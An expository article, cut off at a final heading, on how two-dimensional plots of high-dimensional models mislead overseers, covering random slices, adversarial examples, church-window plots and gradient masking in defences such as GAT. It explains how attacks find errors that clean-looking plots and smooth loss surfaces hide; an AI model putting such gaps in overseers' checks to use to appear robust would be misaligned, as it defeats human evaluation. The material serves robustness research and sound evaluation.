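# How low-dimensional views of high-dimensional models can mislead human overseers

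## What a two-dimensional picture of a model keeps and what it discards

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's answers fit a collection of examples. No one can read that many weights, so people who train, test or oversee networks often look at pictures instead. These include maps of which inputs get which answers, surfaces that show how the error changes with the weights, and scatter plots of the signals inside the network. Here, an overseer is a person who must judge whether a model is safe or reliable and who relies partly on such plots. Each plot has two dimensions, or three drawn in perspective, while the object it depicts has at least thousands and often billions. What a plot preserves depends mostly on geometry that is simple enough to work out by hand.

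### Inputs, weights and activations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The list can be treated as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier assigns a label to every point in this input space, and the surface where the label changes is its decision boundary. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong, and it lies just across that boundary from the original input.

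The weights form a much larger space, in which each point is a setting of all the weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012) describes an image classifier with 60 million weights. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 102.6 billion, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 400 billion.

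Over this space lies the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as an average over the examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here θ is the full list of weights, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for the network's answer on that example. The graph of L is the loss landscape. The gradient of L is the list of slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest rise, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change from place to place. For 60 million weights it would have 3.6 million billion entries, too many to write out. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular principal directions.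 A saddle point is a point where all the slopes are zero and the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, as at a mountain pass.

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to answer. Solar Open has 48 layers, and each passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This 4,096-dimensional activation space is the smallest of these spaces, and it still has about two thousand times as many dimensions as a sheet of paper.

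### A hollow ball, pictured three ways

Three methods produce two-dimensional pictures of such spaces, and each loses different information. A slice shows a function's values along a line or plane through the space, with every other direction held fixed. A projection maps a set of points onto a line or plane and discards the remaining coordinates. An embedding plot is a two-dimensional scatter plot made by an algorithm, such as t-SNE or UMAP, that is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

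Suppose a thin hollow ball of radius 1 has a pea somewhere inside. Its two-dimensional projection is a disc, the same size as the projection of a solid ball of radius 1. *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (Laa, Cook and Valencia, 2019) uses hollow and solid balls to show how projections hide what is inside a shape. With enough points, a careful reader could still tell the projections of these three-dimensional balls apart, because the shell's points crowd towards the rim. The pea is also in the projection, but it is hidden among points from the front and back of the shell.

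A slice through the centre of the ball shows a ring, which makes the hollow obvious. The pea appears only if the slice passes through it. A slice 0.7 above the centre shows a smaller ring, with a radius of 0.71, and a slice more than 1 above the centre shows nothing, although the ball has not changed.

An embedding plot has to flatten curved surfaces in the data, as a map flattens the Earth. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous flattening of a sphere puts some pair of exactly opposite points on the same spot. An algorithm can avoid this only by tearing the surface, and then points that were neighbours across the tear end up far apart at the edges of the plot. If a small cluster of points sat inside the sphere, it would probably appear as a separate blob, and its position wouldn't show that it had been inside.

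Projections can hide structure inside a data set. Laa and colleagues cut thin slices through the centre of a well-known artificial data set on pollen, which has five variables. Zooming in on the slice revealed the word "EUREKA", which projections usually hide. They also examined a classifier of wines with five input variables. One boundary between classes looked almost straight in projection, but slicing showed that it bends near the centre. Slices can miss structure too. *Hole or Grain?* (Laa, Cook and colleagues, 2020) plots two slices through the centre of a four-dimensional cloud with hollows in it, and only one of the slices shows the hollows.

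A function has a value everywhere, so a computer can evaluate it on a plane of no thickness. A finite cloud of points will almost never have a member exactly on a given plane, so a slice of data needs some thickness, which grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For a ball of radius 1, the default rule of Laa and colleagues includes points up to 0.1 from the plane in three dimensions and up to 0.46 in five. In ten dimensions the limit is 0.75, which is hardly a slice. This is why plots of inputs and of the loss are usually slices, while plots of activations are usually projections or embedding plots. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, call the standard two-direction loss plot a projection, though it is a slice because it shows the loss on a plane.

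### How much of a direction a random plane catches

Suppose one direction in the d-dimensional space matters, such as the direction in which a small change makes a classifier fail. Let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction. If somebody who doesn't know u picks an m-dimensional subspace at random (a line if m = 1, a plane if m = 2), how much of u lies in it?

The argument in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) needs only Pythagoras and symmetry. Choose d perpendicular axes with a random orientation, and let the first m of them span the subspace. The squares of u's components along all d axes add up to 1. No axis has any advantage over another, so each square is 1/d on average. The shadow of u on the subspace consists of m of these components, which makes its squared length m/d on average, and its typical length

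$$|Pu| \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

where P stands for projection onto the subspace. For a plane through the space of 224 by 224 colour images, m = 2 and d = 150,528, and the typical length is about 0.0036. A random plane catches roughly a third of one per cent of the direction that matters. To catch half of its length one would need a subspace of about 37,600 dimensions.

The average could in principle hide a decent chance of a lucky plane, but the full distribution rules that out. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy*, a 2026 mathematics paper, proves the exact law for the squared length, a beta distribution with parameters m/2 and (d − m)/2. A short proof in *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) builds the random direction from d independent draws from a bell curve, so that the squared length is the sum of m of the squares divided by the sum of them all.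 For a plane the law reduces to

$$\Pr(|Pu| > t) = (1 - t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$$

For the colour image, projecting u onto a random plane keeps between 0.0012 and 0.0055 of its length in four cases out of five. About one plane in 1,900 keeps more than 0.01 of the length, and the chance that a plane keeps at least a tenth is smaller than one in $10^{328}$.

These lengths determine distances on a plot. If a flat decision boundary lies one unit from a photograph in the direction u, reaching it within a random plane means moving about 1/0.0036, or some 270 units. When each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an all-black and an all-white image are only 388 units apart, so the plot would have to cover most of the width of the input space to show the boundary. If the danger is instead a single bad point one unit away, the plane typically comes no closer to it than 0.999993 units.

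| What the plot shows | Dimensions (d) | Typical part of a fixed direction in a random plane |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer of Solar Open | 4,096 | 0.022 |
| Colour images, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0036 |
| Weights of the 2012 image classifier | 60 million | 0.00018 |
| Weights of Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 0.0000044 |
| Weights of Trinity Large | 400 billion | 0.0000022 |

The case m = 1 shows that random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. Li and colleagues put the expected size of the cosine between two of them at roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. In the image space that is 0.002, which puts the angle within about an eighth of a degree of 90°. This is convenient for plotting, because two random directions can serve as perpendicular axes without adjustment, but both axes are also nearly perpendicular to any particular direction of interest.

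Random projections are well known for nearly preserving the distances between points, which Böttcher and Wheeler note is their appeal. All distances shrink by about the same factor, so rescaling can undo the change. But the factor is only steady when the projection has many dimensions. The *Lecture Notes* version of the result gives a random projection of 1,000 points at least an even chance of keeping every squared distance to within 20 per cent if it has about 1,940 dimensions. With two dimensions, the shrinkage varies by a factor of more than four between unlucky and lucky directions, and pairs of points that are equally far apart can look close or distant by chance.

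None of this applies to a well-chosen plane, because a plane that contains u captures all of it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, warn that random directions for loss plots will likely miss the most relevant features. They list two alternatives: a plane fitted to the path that training took and a plane through three trained solutions. Neither plane is chosen to contain the worst-case direction, the one in which a step of a given length does the most harm. Finding that direction requires searching all d dimensions, usually by optimization, before making the plot.

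### Finding a bad point and ruling one out

Every point on a slice through input space is an actual input, shown with the model's actual answer to it. If an overseer sees even one wrong label on the slice, that proves the model makes an error, however it behaves in the dimensions not shown.

Overseers usually want a universal claim instead, such as "there is no bad point within this distance". That claim covers a ball with 150,528 dimensions, and the plot shows only a disc with no volume in that ball. The disc would look clean if the model were safe throughout the ball, but by the arithmetic above, it would almost certainly also look clean if the boundary were one unit away in a direction nobody had checked. A clean plot therefore barely helps to distinguish the two cases. Checking every point is also infeasible, since trying just two values for each colour number would take $2^{150{,}528}$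 evaluations.

Li and colleagues make the same point about loss plots. If a plot shows the loss curving downwards somewhere, the full landscape also curves downwards there, but the full landscape need not be a bowl just because the plot looks like one. For example, the slice of $x^2 + y^2 - z^2$ at z = 0 is a perfect bowl, but the bottom of that bowl is a saddle point of the full function.

Projecting points by discarding coordinates can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. Two groups that are separate in the projection are therefore separate in the full space, but groups that overlap in the projection may or may not overlap in the full space. In an embedding plot, neither separation nor overlap is guaranteed to reflect the full space, because the algorithm can stretch some distances and shrink others.

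Random sampling can show that errors are rare. If an overseer draws 10,000 images independently from a neighbourhood and the model gets all of them right, then errors make up less than about 0.03 per cent of that neighbourhood, with 95 per cent confidence. This is useful if the only threat is random noise, but much less so against a deliberate attacker. If a flat boundary lies one-fiftieth of the neighbourhood's radius from the photograph, fewer than one random point in a hundred trillion falls beyond it. A plot can illustrate the conclusion that there is no bad point nearby, but the overseer needs something else to support it, such as a proven limit on how fast the model's output can change.

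Two-dimensional plots are still worth drawing. A grid of 50 by 50 points takes 2,500 evaluations, which is feasible where a full search is impossible, and any error it reveals is real. Theory is often no substitute. Li and colleagues turned to plots partly because theoretical results about the loss usually rest on restrictive assumptions. Plots also help people think. *The Loss Landscape*, a short essay, matches altitude to loss, slope to gradient and the sharpness of the terrain to the Hessian, so closely that it considers the landscape hardly a metaphor. It attributes the problem to readers' intuition, which comes from walking on hills with two horizontal directions rather than a billion.

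## Random slices of input space and the errors they miss

To see how a classifier behaves around one photograph, an overseer can plot its answers on a plane through that photograph. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, give the usual recipe. Take an input x and two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and plot

$$V(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = f(x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2)$$

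where f gives the label. For each pair of numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, a program builds the corresponding image, runs the classifier on it and colours one point of the plot according to the answer. The photograph sits at the centre, and the decision boundary appears wherever two colours meet. The recipe leaves the choice of $u_1$ and $u_2$ open, and the look of the plot depends heavily on it.

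### Choosing the axes

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce four slices of one network around the same image, each with the same scale on both axes. In two, the decision boundary near the image bends sharply, and in the third it is almost straight. In the fourth, whose axes are random, the boundary is very far from the image. All four are accurate, yet someone who saw only one could conclude that the boundary is complicated, simple, or too far away to matter. For most networks trained on high-dimensional data, random slices look like the fourth.

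A church window plot makes a model look less robust than a slice along random directions would, because its horizontal axis is an adversarial direction. An attack finds this direction by changing the image step by step to raise the loss until the label changes. The plot therefore always contains an error, and it shows the shape of the region around that error. The vertical axis is traditionally some perpendicular direction, and white marks the correct class. In *DeepAdversaries*, a study of galaxy classifiers, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trace the name to the colours of stained glass. Their own plots use two harmful directions as axes, a change to a single pixel and added telescope noise, and they slice through a layer of 256 activations rather than through the image.

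They also rescale both axes to run from −1 to 1 separately for each image, so white areas of the same size can stand for very different margins, and they warn readers not to compare distances between plots. When they measured distances directly, they found that a training method that aligns the network's treatment of clean and noisy images raised the average distance to a successful one-pixel attack from 16.8 to 38.1. The rescaling removes this kind of difference from the plots.

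Even a slice along an attack's direction can miss the nearest error. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) draw slices through three images: the original, an error found by adding random noise, and an error found by an attack. For a photograph of a panda, random noise with a length of about 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries, while an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded at a distance of only 0.189. Both errors lie in one region with a nearly straight edge. But an attack that was free to reach any wrong label found an image just 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The published slice does not show this error, though it is eight times closer. A church window plot therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, which may be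 much closer.

*Model X-ray* (2024) is a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an attacker's chosen answer. It plots a plane through three inputs and covers a wider area than earlier work did, to show more of the boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses slices to examine several defences, including JPEG compression and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). Its horizontal axis is the gradient of the loss averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and its vertical axis is the part of the ordinary gradient perpendicular to that average. Both axes are informed guesses at harmful directions and are much better than random ones, but nobody has searched for the worst directions. Most of the theory that explains such plots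 dates from 2015 to 2021.

### How much too far away the boundary looks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved how far away the boundary should look in a random slice. Their first theorem concerns affine classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant for each class and choose the class with the highest total. The boundary between any two classes is then flat. Let $\|r^*\|$ be the distance from an image to the nearest boundary in any direction, and $\|r^*_S\|$ the distance to the nearest boundary within a random m-dimensional subspace S. Then, with high probability,

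$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\| \;\le\; \|r^*_S\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|$$

The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on m and the tolerated failure probability, but not on d. The factor √(d/m) appears because the projection of any fixed unit vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace typically has length about √(m/d). Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already found the √d gap between random noise and the worst case for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

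For a plane through the space of 224 by 224 colour images, the factor is √(150,528/2), or about 274, which is close to the 270 units calculated earlier from simple geometry.

This estimate is loose when m is only 2. With the tolerance that Fawzi and colleagues use in their plot of the constants, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, which makes the formula accurate to within about 15 per cent. For m = 2 they are 0.155 and 54. The theorem then places the boundary between 108 and 2,020 times too far away, and for a two-class classifier it guarantees this range with a probability of only 70 per cent. Much of the slack comes from the proof. For a flat boundary between two classes, the exact distribution of the length of a vector's projection onto a random plane gives a median factor of about 330, and a range of about 180 to 850 for four planes in five. The figure of 274 has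 the right order of magnitude, but the factor for a particular plot could easily differ from it by two or three times.

The factor falls quickly as the subspace grows. In a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions, the nearest error is only about ten times farther away than the nearest error in the full space. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with perturbations built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed in a photograph at random positions and in random sizes. These patterns span less than half a per cent of the dimensions, but a combination of them changed the network's label to "Pineapple" without visibly changing the picture.

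Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues extend the theorem. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there and stays on one side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary between two classes. If

$$\kappa\,\|r\| \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where ‖r‖ is the distance to that boundary, for every wrong class whose boundary is close enough to matter, then the earlier bounds hold with an extra factor of 0.875 on the lower one and 1.45 on the upper.

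For a plane through the image space, this condition is extremely strict. With the same constants as before, the smallest ball must have a radius about 20 million times the distance to the boundary. A milder condition may well be enough, since the proof is not tight. But there is a real reason for the dependence on d/m. The walk to the boundary in a random plane is so long that even a slight bend in the boundary can move the crossing point. The evidence for the √(d/m) rule in two-dimensional slices of real networks therefore has to come from measurement.

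Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and full-sized photographs. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for each image, and searched within it for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, from the full space down to subspaces with 1 per cent of the dimensions. The agreement is impressive, but even the smallest subspaces had about eight dimensions for the digits and about 1,500 for the full-sized photographs, so none of these measurements used a plane. The closest example is one illustration with m = 10, in which the network misclassified a cauliflower as an artichoke after a much fainter perturbation than was needed along one random direction.

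Fawzi and colleagues also wanted to check that the boundaries are nearly flat. Curvature is hard to compute in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices, each with the worst-case direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. The boundaries looked nearly flat, except where boundaries with different classes meet. But Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature visible in a slice isn't the curvature in their theorem. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the loss as a function of the input is close to flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. A random axis almost entirely misses those few directions, so we should expect the two curvatures to differ.

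Those few directions are also largely the same across images. The shortest paths from many images to the boundary span only a small part of input space, which is why a single fixed perturbation can fool a network on most images. A direction that fooled the network on some images is therefore a far better candidate for an axis when plotting a new image than a random direction.

Random noise can still reveal a nearby boundary if one uses enough of it. For a linear model, Ford and colleagues relate the distance to the nearest error to the error rate μ under noise that adds a random amount of typical size σ to each colour value:

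$$d(x, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here E is the set of errors and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 fools such a model 1 per cent of the time on images with 3,072 colour values. The noisy images lie about 5.54 from the original, but the formula puts the nearest error at 0.23. Across several networks, most test images fell close to the formula's prediction. An overseer can thus learn much more from counting errors among a few thousand noisy copies than from a random slice with as many points, because each copy lies in a new direction from the original, while the points of the slice all share the same two directions. Counting errors doesn't replace an attack, though. For the panda, the rate of "miniature poodle" errors predicts an error at 0.246, ten times farther away than the indri.

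### No errors in ten million samples

The networks in these experiments made some errors under noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where random sampling finds none. The data are points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point lies on. An ideal boundary is another sphere between the two, and the correct answer for any point is certain because the data follow a known formula.

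They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. Next they ran an attack that moves a point in steps to raise the loss, rescaling it after each step to keep it on its sphere. The attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

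Three slices of this network show what an overseer would have seen. Each slice passes through the common centre of the two spheres, so they appear as circles.

| Axes of the slice | What the slice shows |
|---|---|
| Two random directions | A boundary close to the ideal circle midway between the two data circles |
| One random and one adversarial direction | A boundary badly warped along the adversarial axis, with some points more than 2 from the centre confidently assigned to the inner sphere |
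| Two adversarial directions | The whole outer circle on the wrong side of the boundary |

The network misclassifies a circle that takes up an extremely small part of the outer sphere, but the first slice suggests that it has learned the task perfectly, and the third suggests that it has failed completely.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that rare errors can't be far from typical points. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$ in n dimensions. For μ = 1 per cent and n = 500, this is 0.10. Errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap that holds 1 per cent of the surface must reach almost to the equator.

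The theorem limits how far away errors can be if a model makes any, but it doesn't imply that every model makes them. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it trained on fresh points throughout. With only a million training points, its boundary had the wrong width along more than half of the 500 axes, but it still made no errors in 10 million samples from each sphere, because the excesses and shortfalls cancel at a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues then started the same network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss improved, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. An overseer who followed the average loss, or a random slice, would have missed this deterioration.

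Two-dimensional intuition works quite well for two-dimensional versions of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues trained the first network on 100 points in two dimensions, and it made no errors on the circles. The attack also found no errors in any version they tried with fewer than 100 dimensions.

### Right in the plane, arbitrary off it

Only one direction leads off the sphere data, towards or away from the centre. Far more lead off the set of photographs, which occupies a thin, curved part of input space, and most points in input space look like static. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the number of dimensions missing from the data the codimension, and designed an experiment to isolate its effect. They drew two circles with radii of 1 and 3 in a plane, densely sampled 1,000 training points from each, and then placed the plane in spaces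 with more and more dimensions while keeping the task the same.

A three-dimensional example is enough to show the problem. The best boundary between the two circles of data is an upright cylinder with a radius of 2, which stays 1 unit away from both. Every horizontal slice through it shows the same circle. A trained network gets the slice at height zero right, which is the natural one to draw because it contains all the data. At other heights, the training data does not determine where the network's boundary runs.

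Every training point has a third coordinate of zero, so the weights that multiply this coordinate don't affect the loss and their gradient is zero. Unless the training method also penalizes large weights, they keep their random starting values. Each added dimension brings another set of such weights. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions, robustness to attack fell steadily, averaged over 20 retrained networks.

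A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point does not have this weakness. Moving a point perpendicular to the plane adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the nearest one stays the nearest. In every dimension tested, this classifier was almost perfect on the perturbed points that the networks misclassified. The errors therefore come from what the networks learn, not from the space alone.

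*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the data lie on a plane in three dimensions and the correct boundary within the plane is a sine curve. Neither an ordinary network nor one with standard adversarial training learned a boundary perpendicular to the plane, and the adversarially trained network's boundary also strayed from the sine curve within the plane. Only a network trained on points moved perpendicularly off the plane came close to learning a perpendicular boundary.

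### Pockets, tilted boundaries and dimples

Researchers have also drawn by hand what they think the boundary looks like. These sketches matter because people have them in mind when they read real plots.

The oldest picture shows small pockets of error scattered densely through input space. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) traces it to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples in deep networks, which compared the errors to rational numbers. If a classifier were right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one, a number drawn at random would practically certainly be irrational, yet rational numbers would lie arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Measurements also count against this picture. In the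 main slices that Ford and colleagues show, the error from noise and the error from the attack belong to one connected region. Fawzi and colleagues found errors in random subspaces at about the distance that a flat boundary implies, whereas such subspaces would miss nearly all errors that sat in tiny isolated pockets.

Tanay and Griffin's sketch shows the data as a thin strip and the boundary as a line that crosses it at a shallow angle. The line separates the two classes correctly, but because of the tilt it runs close to the data on both sides. They point out that a random perturbation in this sketch would probably cross the line, although real networks withstand random noise well. This flaw comes from drawing in two dimensions. A random step ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it 47 per cent of the time in two dimensions, but practically never in the space of 224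 by 224 colour images.

For linear classifiers, a well-chosen plane removes the problem. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, use the plane that contains both the direction perpendicular to the boundary and the line joining the centres of the two classes. With θ for the angle between these directions, and i and j for the two centres, the average distance from the data to the boundary is

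$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta$$

when the classes are the same size. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to the data. Everything in the formula is visible in this one plane, so the picture loses nothing that matters for the average distance, even with 784 input dimensions. Training with a stronger penalty on large weights reduces the tilt, at some cost in accuracy on the training data. Tanay and Griffin say that no such reduction to a single angle is possible for neural networks, because their boundaries are not flat.

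Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, call the usual sketch of a decision boundary, a curve winding between clusters of two colours, "highly misleading". Their three-dimensional demonstration places red and blue training points in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal sheet. The usual sketch would suggest vertical walls between the colours, but the network they trained learned a nearly horizontal boundary that stays close to the sheet, dips slightly below the red clusters and rises above the blue ones. On this account, training first pulls the boundary close to the data and then forms the dimples, and an adversarial example is a short step up or down through the boundary. This would explain why the perturbation looks like noise and not like the other class, which lies sideways along the sheet.

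The dimpled sheet makes a more specific prediction than Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles, where the data don't determine the boundary off the plane. But it is also a low-dimensional drawing and has the same flaw that Tanay and Griffin noticed in theirs. In three dimensions, a random step ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it 45 per cent of the time. The dimpled sheet also can't explain every adversarial example, since the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found lie on the data spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider those spheres under-sampled, which would make such errors ordinary failures to learn the task.

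### Does high dimension cause adversarial examples?

Researchers disagree about whether the number of dimensions explains why adversarial examples exist. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is a short step away from any region that isn't too small, whatever the region's shape. This is similar to a result by Gilmer and colleagues. If a classifier assigns a fair share of the sphere to one class, most points of the other classes therefore lie close to that region. The paper also considers images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

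By contrast, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough for a nearly perfect and robust classifier of the two concentric spheres. High dimension helps because it makes the distances between points predictable. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther from one another and from the inner ones. Joining all pairs closer than a threshold just above √2 therefore links the inner points into one group and leaves the outer points isolated.

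Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of dimension directly. They trained one linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at the original size of 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The ratio of these lengths is very close to the factor by which enlarging the images increases all distances. The perturbations were equally visible at both sizes, so the classifier was no more fragile with fifty times as many dimensions.

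The dispute matters less than it seems for reading slices, because these classifiers are affine, so the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies without any assumption about curvature. In a random plane, the boundary appears about 20 times farther away than it is for the small digits and about 141 times farther for the large ones. A random slice of the enlarged model exaggerates the distance seven times as much as a slice of the original, even though the enlarged model is no more vulnerable.

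The same holds for a model with no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin describe images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, and the shortest way to change its answer is to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice. A random slice would still show the boundary about 71 times too far away. Near the centre it would look as clean as a random slice of a fragile classifier, so an overseer could not use it to tell which of the two they had.

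Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, where straight-line distance is at least a rough guide to how different two inputs look. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect most of the geometry to carry over to other data in principle, but say its relevance to text would depend on whether distance means something comparable there, for instance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words.

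## Smooth loss plots offered as evidence that a defence works

Most attacks on image classifiers find errors by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's colour values. Gradient masking occurs when this gradient no longer leads towards the model's errors. Attacks that rely on the gradient then miss errors that may be as close to the image as before, so the model looks robust. Researchers who propose a defence therefore need to rule masking out. One common check is to plot the loss on a plane around a test image and see whether the surface is smooth.

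### How masking hides errors

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a network on single-step attacks, which compute the gradient once and move the full allowed distance in the direction it gives. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range. The network correctly classified 71 per cent of ordinary images and 88.5 per cent of images altered by a single-step attack. Its accuracy was zero under an attack with the same limit that recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps.

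Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply right beside the image, then quickly fell. A single large step jumps over this ridge and lands where the loss is low. When single-step training suddenly collapses into this state, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.

Other defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, either by using operations with no usable derivative, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within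 the original papers' perturbation limits. Under attack, the six kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy, not counting any adversarial training used alongside them, and the seventh kept 55 per cent. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, all of which concern the results of attacks and none of which involves surface plots. For example, one sign is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, and another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

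### The surface plots for GAT

The usual plot shows the loss, instead of the label, on a slice through a test image. One axis is the gradient direction and the other is perpendicular to it. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) used this kind of plot to check their own single-step defence, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT). Their first axis is the sign of the gradient, so a step along it changes every colour value by the same amount. GAT adds a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and for the attacked version.

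They plotted the surface for three networks. It was convoluted for the network trained on plain single-step attacks, and smooth for the one trained on multi-step attacks and for GAT. They described the smooth surfaces as "verifying the absence of gradient masking". The table gives their accuracy figures for the three training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

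| Training method | Loss surface | No attack | Single-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step attacks | Convoluted | 92.9% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step attacks | Smooth | 82.7% | 54.6% | 44.6% |
| GAT | Smooth | 80.5% | 57.4% | 47.3% |

The comparison was useful because the method with the convoluted surface left no robustness. But the smooth surface for GAT showed only that the loss changes gradually on one plane around one image, which is weak evidence that there was no masking. The gradient was the only axis of the plane chosen using information about the model, and the check was supposed to establish whether the gradient leads to the errors. The second axis was chosen at random. Because these images have 3,072 colour values, if the nearest error lay in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, a random axis would typically capture less than 2 per cent of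 that direction's length.

The accuracy figures for GAT also show that an attack can climb a smooth surface and still miss errors. GAT kept 53.1 per cent accuracy under a 500-step attack on the standard loss, but only 47.8 per cent under a 100-step attack on a different loss. Both attacks followed gradients, so GAT's gradients were usable, but the standard loss was a poorer guide to the errors. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted both losses, and both surfaces were smooth for GAT. An overseer could not have learned from either plot that the first attack would overstate the accuracy by more than five percentage points.

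Sriramanan and colleagues had much better evidence than the plots. Restarting a 50-step attack up to 1,000 times from random points only lowered accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from 53.2 to 52.1 per cent. Gradient-free attacks found fewer errors than the best gradient-based ones, and accuracy fell to zero when the permitted perturbation was large enough.

### How GAT fared in later tests

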